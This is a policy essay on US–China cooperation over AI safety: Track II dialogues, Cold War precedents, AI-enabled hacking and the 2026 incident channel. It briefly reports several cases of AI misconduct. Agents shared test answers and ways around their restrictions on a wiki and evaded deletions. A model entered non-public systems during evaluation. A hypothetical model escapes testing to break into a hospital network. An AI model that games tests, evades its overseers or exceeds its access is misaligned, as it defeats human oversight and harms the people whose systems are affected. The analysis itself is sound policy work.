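The longest-running unofficial talks concern military AI. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have held 14 rounds since October 2019, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). The participants are more often former officials and security specialists than AI scientists. Colin Kahl, who led the American side for several years, had been a senior Pentagon official, and the most prominent person on the Chinese side has been Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister.

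The participants explained their methods at a public event, recorded in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). For the first few years they published nothing. Each side wrote memos on how AI systems fail, because a country that thinks its rival is ignoring those failures may be tempted to neglect safety too. They also played war games about accidents, sometimes on mixed teams, without saying which country had caused the accidents. In August 2024 they published a glossary of AI terms. Dong Ting, a Chinese participant, said the work on terms such as "meaningful human control" was useful more for showing why the two sides defined them differently than for producing a common definition.

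Singapore is another meeting place. It hosted scientific exchanges in 2025 and 2026, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists contributors from Fudan University and the Chinese company Huawei. A neutral host is useful when American and Chinese researchers can't be sure of getting visas to each other's countries. Some countries with strong AI research could not easily play this part. According to *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026), Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China in AI research between 2000 and 2021, while Canada, France and Japan built stronger ties with both.

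Several of the Chinese participants belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) trace it to a group of well-connected Chinese AI experts. It links universities and state-backed laboratories, and so far it has mainly represented China in international discussions and done little testing of models. The association therefore gives foreigners an obvious place to start if they want to talk about AI safety in China, but its members depend on the state for their positions.

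### Prestige and access to leaders

Hinton, Bengio and Yao have all won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, so AI researchers can match the prestige of the Pugwash physicists. In October 2026 around 400 researchers called for an international body to enforce safety standards (Reuters, 2026).

But leading scientists disagree about the danger itself. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks fears of human extinction are baseless. The Chinese members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue were also more doubtful than the Americans that AI would soon match people at most intellectual work. The physicist Edward Teller, who helped design the American hydrogen bomb, disagreed with the Pugwash scientists mostly about policy. He campaigned against the test ban, but he agreed with them about what a hydrogen bomb would do to a city. A politician today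 who dislikes the IDAIS proposals can cite an equally famous scientist who denies that the problem exists.

Chinese scientists seem to have easier access to their leaders than American scientists do, as Soviet scientists did. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist, briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, in April 2025. Three months later he warned at China's main AI conference that people could lose control of systems that improve themselves, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. In July 2026 President Xi mentioned loss of control over AI in a speech, apparently for the first time. The scientists' warnings may have prompted this, but a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* doubts that China's leaders mean the same thing by "loss of control" as safety researchers do. An essay in the Party's main theoretical journal the day before the speech suggested a broader worry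 about preserving human judgement and power.

American researchers have had more difficulty influencing their government. On 30 April 2026 Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean who advises on AI policy, and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark warned of existential risks from AI at a meeting on Capitol Hill, as Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports. Senator Bernie Sanders, who has no influence over President Trump's China policy, hosted the meeting. Kahl had easier access to the Biden White House than he has to Trump's. The warnings that moved the Trump administration that spring came largely from companies. Anthropic had told officials what its new Mythos model could do, and American bank chiefs had told the Treasury secretary how vulnerable their banks were.

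### Knowledge and money

Governments need expert advice on AI at least as much as they needed it on seismology in 1958. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that tests for extreme risks are still immature in both countries, and that a model can change after release because its developer updates it or users discover new abilities. R. David Edelman, a former White House official who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, says that Chinese contacts now also complain that the technology is moving faster than their government can. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he says that serving officials don't have time for a hundred hours of discussion or fifty-page studies.

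Researchers in the two countries can prepare this advice from a common literature, which Pugwash's members often lacked because much of their subject was secret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives both governments the same summary of the evidence, and *The Singapore Consensus* (2025) sets out a shared list of research problems, such as how to measure dangerous abilities and how to monitor a system in use. Researchers can also experiment on the same open-weight models without asking permission.

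Companies, though, often hold the most important facts. In 2026 Anthropic refused to give a Chinese think tank access to its model Mythos, according to a New York Times report cited by Semafor. American academics cannot examine the weights of Mythos either. None of the four IDAIS statements lists anyone identified as working for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. By contrast, several Pugwash physicists had helped build the bomb or still advised their governments on it. AI professors at a meeting can explain how to test a model for dangerous abilities, but they may not know that a company has just trained a model that has them.

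Inviting more company staff would bring in that knowledge, but it would weaken another of Pugwash's advantages. No physicist at the 1967 talks in Moscow stood to lose customers by describing a weakness of missile defences. An engineer at Anthropic who explains how to make a model more reliable may be helping Zhipu sell one, and may also be breaking a contract. IDAIS avoids part of the problem because the organisation that runs it takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, but its guests still have their employers' interests to consider. Trade policy makes things worse. Senior Zhipu scientists signed the Beijing and Venice statements. The United States put the company on a trade blacklist in January 2025, and nobody from Zhipu signed in Shanghai that July, though the blacklisting may not have been the reason.

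Some people can represent AI developers without working for one. Chris Meserole, who helped start the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, now heads the Frontier Model Forum, an association of American AI companies. He can probably say more about industry practice than a professor, although he too answers to companies with commercial interests.

American and Chinese AI researchers are well placed to do some of what Pugwash did, such as giving officials common terms, test designs and a realistic idea of what the other side fears. They would struggle to reassure either government about the other's secret or unreleased models, which is closer to what the Pugwash physicists tried to do for missiles.

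### Did unofficial talks produce the nuclear statement?

The most likely example of American and Chinese AI researchers influencing their governments is the November 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was not a formal agreement, as Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes, but it was the first thing the two leaders had agreed on about military AI.

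Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* states that five years of dialogue with Tsinghua laid "the groundwork" for the decision. Kahl was more cautious, saying that the participants had found they agreed on human control of nuclear launches and that the presidents then endorsed the principle. The two teams had publicly offered to support both governments in April 2024, seven months before the statement, in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

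The timing fits, but if the dialogue persuaded any officials, they were probably Chinese, because American officials did not need persuading. In September 2019, a month before the dialogue began, the general in charge of the Pentagon's AI centre publicly argued against using AI in nuclear command. The Biden administration made human control official policy in 2022.

The evidence that the dialogue influenced the statement is thin. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) reports that Chinese officials were already showing signs of interest in the subject by November 2023, and that outside experts thought it a likely point of agreement. The dialogue may have persuaded officials by then, or the idea may have been obvious enough for both governments to reach it without help. The statement also followed months of reported Chinese resistance to nuclear arms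 talks of any kind, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, so Beijing's decision may have had more to do with the general state of relations than with AI.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later described the statement as the result of official talks in a Los Angeles Times article, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The presidents discussed AI in California in 2023, their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 with disappointing results, and the leaders agreed on the nuclear principle that November. The article does not mention the unofficial talks, but this is weak evidence that they didn't contribute, since a newspaper has limited space and an official has little reason to share the credit.

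Better evidence would show that the dialogue caused a change. A Chinese memo recommending the principle and citing the discussions would be strong evidence, especially if earlier memos had opposed it. So would testimony from the Chinese officials who negotiated the statement, or a draft showing that they had copied wording from the unofficial talks. Evidence that officials had read the glossary would be less convincing, because they might have agreed to the same thing anyway. Edelman says unofficial talks are useful partly because governments keep "total deniability", but this also means real influence may leave almost no record.

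Later claims of influence face the same problem. Concordia AI's *China, US launch AI dialogue* reports that in May 2026 a scholar at Tsinghua's CISS recommended several narrow measures, including a way for the two countries to communicate about AI incidents. Kelly and colleagues report that American officials announced plans for an incident line four months later. But Xi had apparently favoured an emergency channel for AI as early as 2023, and the Los Angeles Times attributes the renewed interest in the spring of 2026 to alarm over Mythos. A group of Americans visited China that May to discuss loss of control. They write in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* that a newspaper confirmed during their trip that AI was already on the agenda for the presidents' summit.

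## What makes cooperation easier now than it was in the Cold War?

Scientists can persuade governments only when they have some reason to listen. The United States and China have more reason to work together, in several ways, than the United States and the Soviet Union had, although each advantage has a drawback.

### Attackers who threaten both countries

AI has made hacking easy enough for small groups to threaten large countries. In September 2026, Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group that had used Claude to find several flaws in a major security product that were unknown to its maker. At least two members were undergraduates at a university in Hunan, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (AFP, 2026) reports that programmers in California used AI to build a worm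 (a program that spreads by itself) that could have compromised millions of accounts on the Chinese app WeChat.

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September but gave no figure, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers were combining widely available hacking software with cheap open models, or with closed models they accessed through illegal resellers. The centre said they were exploiting no new weaknesses, but were working faster, more cheaply and more persistently. Three weeks earlier, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) had reported that experts did not yet see attacks increasing in line with the number of flaws that AI was finding.

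The most detailed numbers come from Japan, where companies must report leaks of personal data. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the regulator received fewer than 200 reports of unauthorised access a month from April to June, then 830 in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for September and 1,256 for the whole previous fiscal year. Many of these attacks probably involved AI. One break-in at a cloud company can lead many of its customers to file reports, so attacks may have risen less than reports did.

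On 5 December the FBI warned that hackers using AI had been attacking critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). There are no comparable public figures for China. Its state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that AI was making attacks on Chinese infrastructure much cheaper. He named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, but did not claim that anyone had used them against China.

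The superpowers also wanted to keep dangerous technology from third parties. In August 1967 they submitted identical drafts of what became the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only a government could build a nuclear bomb, but a few students can now find serious software flaws. Washington and Beijing therefore face more attackers who threaten them both, although keeping AI from those attackers is much harder than keeping plutonium from small states was.

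However, some of the attackers may work for one of the two governments. In the summer of 2026, a Chinese engineer released Artex, which uses AI agents to automate work that people used to do. It was made for testing defences, but hackers adapted it for attacks. According to *ARTEX* (Cornelißen, 2026), the security company CrowdStrike says a Chinese espionage group used it against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within eleven days in October. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group got into nine of them.

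American officials also think hackers tied to China most likely used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems, according to a New York Times report cited in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026). Reuters could not verify that report (The Jerusalem Post, *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*). Beijing denies hacking, and in August a foreign ministry spokesman called the United States the world's biggest "hacking and surveillance empire" and accused the National Security Agency of attacking China's National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's official time (Global Times, *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head*, 2026).

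These accusations matter because the FBI named no culprits, and the Japanese figures do not separate criminals from spies. The accusations also limit what the two governments can tell each other. Suppose American officials find a flaw in software that hospitals in both countries use. Warning Beijing would protect Chinese hospitals, but Chinese hackers could use the flaw against American hospitals that had not yet fixed it. American spies might also lose a way into Chinese networks. The two governments could more easily share the addresses of servers that a criminal gang was using, provided neither government employed the gang.

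### Fear of losing control

Both governments also have reason to worry about their own AI. A government that depends on AI to run its army, police or electricity grid would lose much of its power if those systems stopped obeying it. Each government therefore has a selfish reason to want better controls, even if it doesn't trust or like its rival. Cold War leaders had a narrower fear, that one of their own officers would fire a nuclear weapon without orders, but it was enough to interest both sides in coded locks on those weapons.

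Chinese officials have become more explicit about this danger. In September 2026, TC260, a national standards committee, published the third version of its guidance on AI risks, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*. The framework's preface notes that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and calls for vigilance in case it develops faster than people can foresee or control.

On 17 September Chen's ministry described how agents linked to OpenAI had taken over a German programmers' wiki in May and June while carrying out tests. According to CCTV News' *AI“劫持”网站并偷建“地下论坛” 国安部披露细节* (2026), the agents posted more than 10,000 messages, sharing test answers and ways around their restrictions. When administrators deleted pages, the agents made backups and directed one another to new pages. The ministry complained that the company had known for weeks but had not promptly told the public. Beijing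 had an obvious interest in embarrassing an American company, but a duty to report incidents would still address its complaint.

The US and Chinese governments may still fear losing the AI race more than they fear losing control of AI. Brian Tse, who heads the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told AFP that the Chinese government sees AI as something like electricity or the car, which regulation can manage. When reporters asked President Trump about a coordinated slowdown, he said that the United States was leading China and "frankly I want to keep it that way". Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University, said that China worries about others using "security" as a tool to restrict its technology.

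Each government may also trust its own controls more than its rival's. In the earlier payoff example, a country gains 10 points by racing alone, and each country loses 100 in a catastrophe. Suppose a government puts the risk of catastrophe at 3% if it races alone and 12% if its rival does. It will want to race, because the gain of 10 outweighs an expected loss of 3. But if the rival is racing, giving it a safety method that cuts the risk from 12% to 8% reduces the first government's expected loss by 4 points. A government that trusts its own controls may therefore refuse limits on development but still have reason to share safety advice, unless the advice would also make the rival's models much stronger.

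### Trade and travel

Most Americans would hardly have noticed if trade with the Soviet Union had stopped. In the year of the Cuban missile crisis, it was worth only tens of millions of dollars. The table compares approximate trade figures for one of the busiest years of the Cold War with those for recent years.

| | United States and Soviet Union | United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| **Goods trade in a year** | $4.5 billion in 1979 (about $20 billion in today's money) | $415 billion in 2025 |
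| **Share of all American goods trade** | 1% | 7% |
| **Visitors to the United States** | 50,000 Soviet citizens on exchange programmes in the thirty years from 1958 | 1.6 million people from China in 2024 |

At the 2024 rate, as many people arrive from China in eleven days as came on the Soviet exchanges in thirty years.

Trade could help cooperation in two ways. First, an accident in one country would also hurt the other. If a runaway AI system shut down the port of Shanghai, American shops would soon run short of goods. Second, each government can withhold trade if its rival breaks a promise. The sceptical government in the payoff example would stop racing if it expected a penalty worth more than 5 points, and a loss of trade could be that penalty. Washington had much less trade to withhold from Moscow during the Cold War. President Jimmy Carter cancelled the sale of 17 million tonnes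 of grain in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but the Soviet Union bought grain from Argentina and elsewhere, and President Reagan ended the embargo the next year.

But Washington and Beijing already use trade restrictions against each other. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. In April 2025, during a tariff war, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths, a group of metals used in electric motors and missiles. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, and some foreign car factories soon had to stop work for lack of parts. A government that has already cut off chips cannot threaten to do so again over a broken promise on AI, although it can offer to resume sales as a reward. Each country is also trying to depend less on the other. Their trade fell by more than a quarter in a year, from about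 $580 billion in 2024.

The United States and China can hurt each other economically, and this has produced some restraint. In October 2025 China announced much wider controls on rare earths, and Trump threatened an additional tariff of 100%. Three weeks later both agreed to hold off for a year. This is only modest evidence that they would show similar restraint on AI, because manufacturers notice within weeks when their supplies stop, but people abroad may not notice a secret training run.

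### Less hostility, but no near-disaster

American relations with China are poor, but less dangerous than relations with the Soviet Union were in late 1962. That October, a Soviet missile shot down an American spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot, while American bombers stood ready for nuclear war. American and Chinese troops have not fought each other in a war since Korea, and Trump and Xi met twice in 2026. If the United States could give the Soviet Union safety advice within months of the missile crisis, hostility alone should not prevent it from advising China now.

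But the crisis may have made the two sides more willing to cooperate. One of Khrushchev's letters to Kennedy took about twelve hours to arrive and be translated, when either leader might have started a war by mistake. Eight months later their governments agreed to set up the hotline. Tse calls the recent AI incidents "warning shots", but none has made an American or Chinese leader fear that his country could be destroyed overnight.

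Cooperation did not always need a near-disaster. The United States was already fitting locks to its nuclear weapons before the Cuban missile crisis, and no such scare preceded the campaign to eradicate smallpox. A near-disaster can also make an arms race worse. The Soviet Union backed down over Cuba partly because it had only a few dozen long-range missiles, and within ten years it had built more of them than the United States. A serious AI accident might convince one government that it needed stronger AI of its own.

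So the Cuban missile crisis is not a good reason for the US and China to wait for an accident before talking. But better relations don't guarantee cooperation, as Washington showed in the 1990s when it refused to share nuclear safety devices with China.

### What each side learns by talking

Talks may be worth holding even if they produce no agreement. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, defended the planned AI talks on these grounds in July 2026. She said they give the United States "visibility" into where China is going with AI and what has succeeded or failed there (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chu regards this as a matter of American self-preservation.

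This advantage is not new. In 1976 Scowcroft cited access to Soviet officials and closed regions as a reason to renew the science agreements. It is also unclear whether talks would reveal more now than they did then. Americans can already read Chinese research papers and test Chinese open-weight models, whereas they could not test Soviet missiles. But satellites, which could count missile silos, cannot show what an unreleased model can do. Official talks are probably most useful for learning what papers and satellites don't reveal, such as which accidents Chinese leaders fear and whom they would call if one happened.

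Chu also asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". A Chinese official who reads this has good reason to say as little as possible about weak points in Chinese systems, even though a discussion of accidents has to cover them. Beijing could also send people who know too little to give anything away, and then Washington would gain neither safety nor intelligence.

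Spying does not always ruin such exchanges. China's weapons scientists tolerated it from their American visitors in the 1990s, although the contacts ended after the Cox Report. AI talks would probably last longer if they began with information both sides would willingly share, such as how to define an incident and how to confirm that a warning is genuine, and left intrusive questions about particular models for later.

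### Which kinds of cooperation benefit

Attackers who threaten both countries are the closest thing to an external hazard, as long as neither government employs them. They give both governments a reason to exchange warnings and repair software, but not to stop building stronger models. Trade is more useful for mutual restraint because its penalties and rewards could make a promise worth keeping.

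Fear of losing control of AI affects cooperation on both reducing hazards and restraining development. Even a government that trusts its own systems can benefit from warnings and from safer systems in the rival country. But a government will hold back its development only if it thinks its own AI could escape control too, and if that danger outweighs what it expects to gain by racing.

Lower hostility and the value of talking do not directly affect either. Less hostility might make falling behind a little less frightening, but Trump's answer about the slowdown suggests that the effect is small so far. Both factors mainly make it easier to arrange meetings and keep them going, which helps any form of cooperation but does not give either government a reason to accept limits on its AI.

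## What have Washington and Beijing agreed on AI, and which precedents does it resemble?

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold regular talks about AI and to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Their leaders had also endorsed human control over some military decisions. The two countries had not agreed to any limits on AI development.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Washington said afterwards that it had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and Beijing said it had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was president.

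Biden and Xi made their statement on human control of nuclear weapons at a meeting in Lima that November. Both governments included the statement in their own accounts of the meeting, so each had publicly accepted it, but neither offered the other a way to check that it was complying.

When President Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, the United States had recently sanctioned three Chinese firms whose satellite images had helped Iran strike American forces, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). The consultancy Concordia AI reported that the two countries had launched an AI dialogue. According to China's commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the first session took place only in September, during trade talks in the United States. At those talks, on 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent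 proposed a way for the two governments to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc notes that Bessent kept export controls on chips out of the discussion.

Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. The White House published a list of results that included an AI dialogue and an incident channel, shortly after Kelly and colleagues had written that the summit produced no formal AI agreement. They were partly right, because each government issued its own summary and there was no joint text. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both summaries. Beijing's full list is in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), where AI is the seventh of eight items.

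| | Washington's account | Beijing's account |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| **Subject** | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| **Next exchange** | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| **What the channel covers** | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| **Military AI, at Shenzhen in November** | The leaders agreed that humans should be involved in major military decisions | Xi said that AI should always remain under human control |

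"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference is probably harmless if both governments mean the same systems. It could matter in an emergency, because many researchers use "superintelligence" only for AI far more capable than people, which would exclude every model that has caused an incident so far.

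In a 10 November speech reported in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Beijing's September summary includes neither subject.

It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. The governments had not announced a date for it by 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Two days later, Trump and Xi discussed AI during a meeting of about an hour in Shenzhen, and one or both governments may count that as the exchange. But neither Beijing's account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), nor Bessent's remarks to reporters afterwards mentioned a separate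 session of the AI dialogue.

Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of it: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". These are different promises. If a general orders an attack and a drone then chooses its own targets, that would break the first promise but not the third.

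The Chinese account of Shenzhen includes Xi's general remark about human control but no agreement on military AI. Beijing may have accepted Bessent's version without publicizing it, or Bessent may have taken a remark by Xi as a firmer commitment than Xi intended. The two presidents also missed an obvious chance to put something about AI in writing when they agreed to a statement with Vladimir Putin of Russia that same day. In the statement, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three leaders promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. It does not mention AI, so it neither repeats the 2024 pledge nor extends it to Russia.

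### Chips and global rules

On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover chips in data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was still Nvidia's H200, and that Chinese companies had ordered few. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the restrictions came after a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy led Nvidia's chief executive to resign.

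The restrictions come closer than anything else in the record to limiting AI development, but one country imposed them on the other. They don't slow American developers, and they give Beijing reason to suspect that any American proposal for a joint limit is meant to keep China behind.

They did not stop the Shenzhen meeting, though. A Cold War parallel is the Moscow summit of May 1972. Nixon had mined the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, two weeks earlier, but Brezhnev received him anyway, and they signed SALT I and the ABM Treaty.

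At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump also opposed global regulation that could "control or stifle" AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) paraphrased him. China takes nearly the opposite view. In September a foreign ministry spokesman said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, while China would also keep talking to the United States (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). This disagreement need not prevent a deal between the two countries, since SALT I was also bilateral. A bigger obstacle is that Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

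### The hotline and the 1971 agreement

Reporters compared the incident channel with the Cold War hotline. American and Soviet negotiators signed the hotline memorandum in Geneva on 20 June 1963. It specified only that the link was for "time of emergency", but set out in detail how it would work. The main cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup. Each side sent text in its own language on teleprinters, because leaders talking by telephone might misunderstand each other. Each government had to keep its end working continuously and deliver messages promptly to its leader.

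The link opened on 30 August, and its operators exchanged test messages around the clock. Leaders first used it in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used the link to tell Premier Kosygin that American carrier aircraft were on their way to help. Without the message, the Soviet fleet nearby might have mistaken the aircraft for an attack.

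The hotline left it to each leader to decide what was worth reporting. In September 1971 the two countries created actual duties to report, in an agreement usually called the Accidents Measures Agreement. Each promised to notify the other immediately of:

- an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war;
- unidentified objects on its missile warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if these could create such a risk;
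- planned missile launches that would go beyond its own territory in the direction of the other country.

The country that owned the weapon also had to try to disarm or destroy it. After an unexplained nuclear incident, both had to avoid actions the other could misread, and either could ask for information. Urgent messages would go over the hotline. In 1985 the two governments clarified that they would also consult about nuclear incidents involving terrorists or other unauthorised groups.

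| | Hotline (1963) | Accidents Measures Agreement (1971) | Incident channel (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What triggers a message** | A leader's judgement that there is an emergency | Listed events | A "serious" incident, with no public definition |
| **Who answers** | Operators on duty, who pass the message to the leader | The same operators, for urgent messages | Not public |
| **What the sender must tell** | Nothing in particular | That a listed event has happened or will happen | Not public |
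| **What happens next** | The leaders decide | The owner tries to make the weapon harmless; either side may ask questions | Not public |

Like the 1971 agreement, the incident channel covers accidents with a dangerous technology, but on paper it is even vaguer than the hotline, which specified where messages would go. The governments may have settled more in private. Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as summarised by EconoTimes, that they still lack shared criteria for reporting an incident and a common idea of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

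The incident channel's usefulness depends partly on who staffs it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Beijing refused the American defence secretary's request for a call with his Chinese counterpart. In September 2026 the two militaries promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", which may help if an AI incident looks like a military attack. But Bessent negotiated the incident channel during trade talks, and a treasury is an odd choice to receive urgent reports of a runaway model, especially outside office hours.

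Clear duties do not guarantee that governments will warn each other either. In November 1979, staff at an American warning centre saw signs of a huge Soviet missile attack because a training scenario had got into the live system. Brezhnev learned of the false alarm from the press and complained to President Carter. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system gave a false warning of American launches, which the West heard about only after the Cold War. The 1971 agreement was arguably meant to cover such events, but governments dislike announcing that their own safeguards have failed.

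### If a model escapes its test

Suppose an American company is testing how well a new model can hack, and mistakenly leaves the test connected to the internet, as happened in several tests disclosed in 2026. On Monday the model breaks into the network of a hospital group in Chengdu, copies patient files and installs a program that lets it return. On Tuesday the hospital group's engineers find an intruder working from a rented American server and report it to the Chinese authorities within hours, as Chinese rules require. On Thursday the company discovers what happened when it reads its records.

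Under the hotline's rules alone, Xi could send Trump a message on Tuesday, but neither leader would have to use the line. A rule like the 1971 one would let Beijing ask for an explanation that day and require Washington to notify Beijing as soon as it knew about the incident. It would also require Washington to get the company to shut down the model, cancel the passwords the model had stolen and look for copies of it.

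It is hard to tell what the incident channel would require anyone to do. A hospital break-in might count as serious only if it endangered patients. If Beijing asked whether the break-in was an American operation, the White House could truthfully deny knowing about it, then have to correct itself two days later. The correction might take much longer, because no federal law requires the company to tell Washington, and California's law could allow it 15 days to tell the state.

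A useful warning would include the servers and accounts the model used, a description of the program it left behind, and whether that program was still running. None of this requires revealing the model's weights or how the company trained it, but the warning might reveal a software flaw that American hospitals had not yet fixed.

Beijing would also have to decide whether to believe the warning, since an American intelligence agency might claim that a model had escaped if China caught it stealing files. The company's complete records would be good evidence that the break-in was an accident, but they would also show how its model attacks computers. A trusted third party might examine the records, or the two governments could agree in advance on a short list of facts that would support such a claim.

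AI models are also harder to assign to a government than nuclear weapons, which belonged to one of the two superpowers unless stolen. Bessent spoke of each government reporting incidents involving "its" models, as EconoTimes paraphrases him. Which government should report is clear enough for an unreleased American model, but much less clear for a Chinese open-weight model that a criminal is running on a server in Singapore. The superpowers took fourteen years to extend the 1971 agreement to cover terrorists, and an AI agreement would need a similar provision almost immediately.

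The example is plausible. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a service that publishes statistics on Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. Australia is an American ally, and the same event in a Chinese government system would probably have caused far more alarm.

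### What kind of cooperation this is

Everything on AI in the public record is a warning, an exchange of practice or a limit on use.

| Item | Kind | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Exchange of practice | One meeting |
| Human control of nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Limit on use | In both governments' accounts; not binding |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Exchange of practice | In both accounts; one session confirmed |
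| Incident channel, September 2026 | Warning | In both accounts; details not public |
| Testing before release, November 2026 | Exchange of practice | An American expectation |
| Humans in major military decisions, November 2026 | Limit on use | In the American account only |
| Limits on training or releasing models | Limit on development | None |

The lack of any limit on AI development is only weak evidence that AI contains nothing an agreement could easily single out and check, because there is no sign that the two governments ever discussed what a limit would count. The problem of mutual restraint explains the lack of a limit at least as well. Trump said he wanted to stay ahead, and a government that prefers racing to restraint will not agree to a limit even if inspectors could enforce it perfectly.

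Private ownership of AI companies seems to have affected what the governments promised more than whether they could agree. The promises cover the governments' armies and their messages to each other, which the governments control. Neither government announced any new rule requiring companies to report what goes wrong.

Washington and Beijing have publicly committed only to exchanging views, a caution consistent with the worry that safety research also strengthens a rival. Kyle Chan of Brookings has said they might begin by sharing limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, EconoTimes reports. Bessent's plan to compare tests is somewhat bolder, but still fairly safe if the officials keep the test questions to themselves.

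Washington and Beijing agreed to warn of serious AI incidents even though they disagreed about the danger and about what to call the technology. The acid rain convention similarly did not settle who was responsible for killing Norway's fish. But the two governments may find it harder to define a serious incident than to promise to report one, because a definition requires them to agree on what they are afraid of.

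The military pledges are harder to explain. Deliberate use by states is the AI risk least like smallpox, so agreement on it might have seemed least likely, yet the leaders apparently addressed it twice. The most likely reason is that the pledges were easy to make, since no president wants a machine to start a war without him and neither country can check what the other does. Criminals who use AI to attack both countries are the closest thing to a common enemy, but the two governments have announced no measure aimed specifically at them. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi told Trump in September that they could jointly prevent the misuse of AI, and in Shenzhen Xi praised their existing cooperation against online fraud. But each government accuses the other of employing hackers, which makes it awkward to pursue hackers together.

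### Whether diplomacy can keep up

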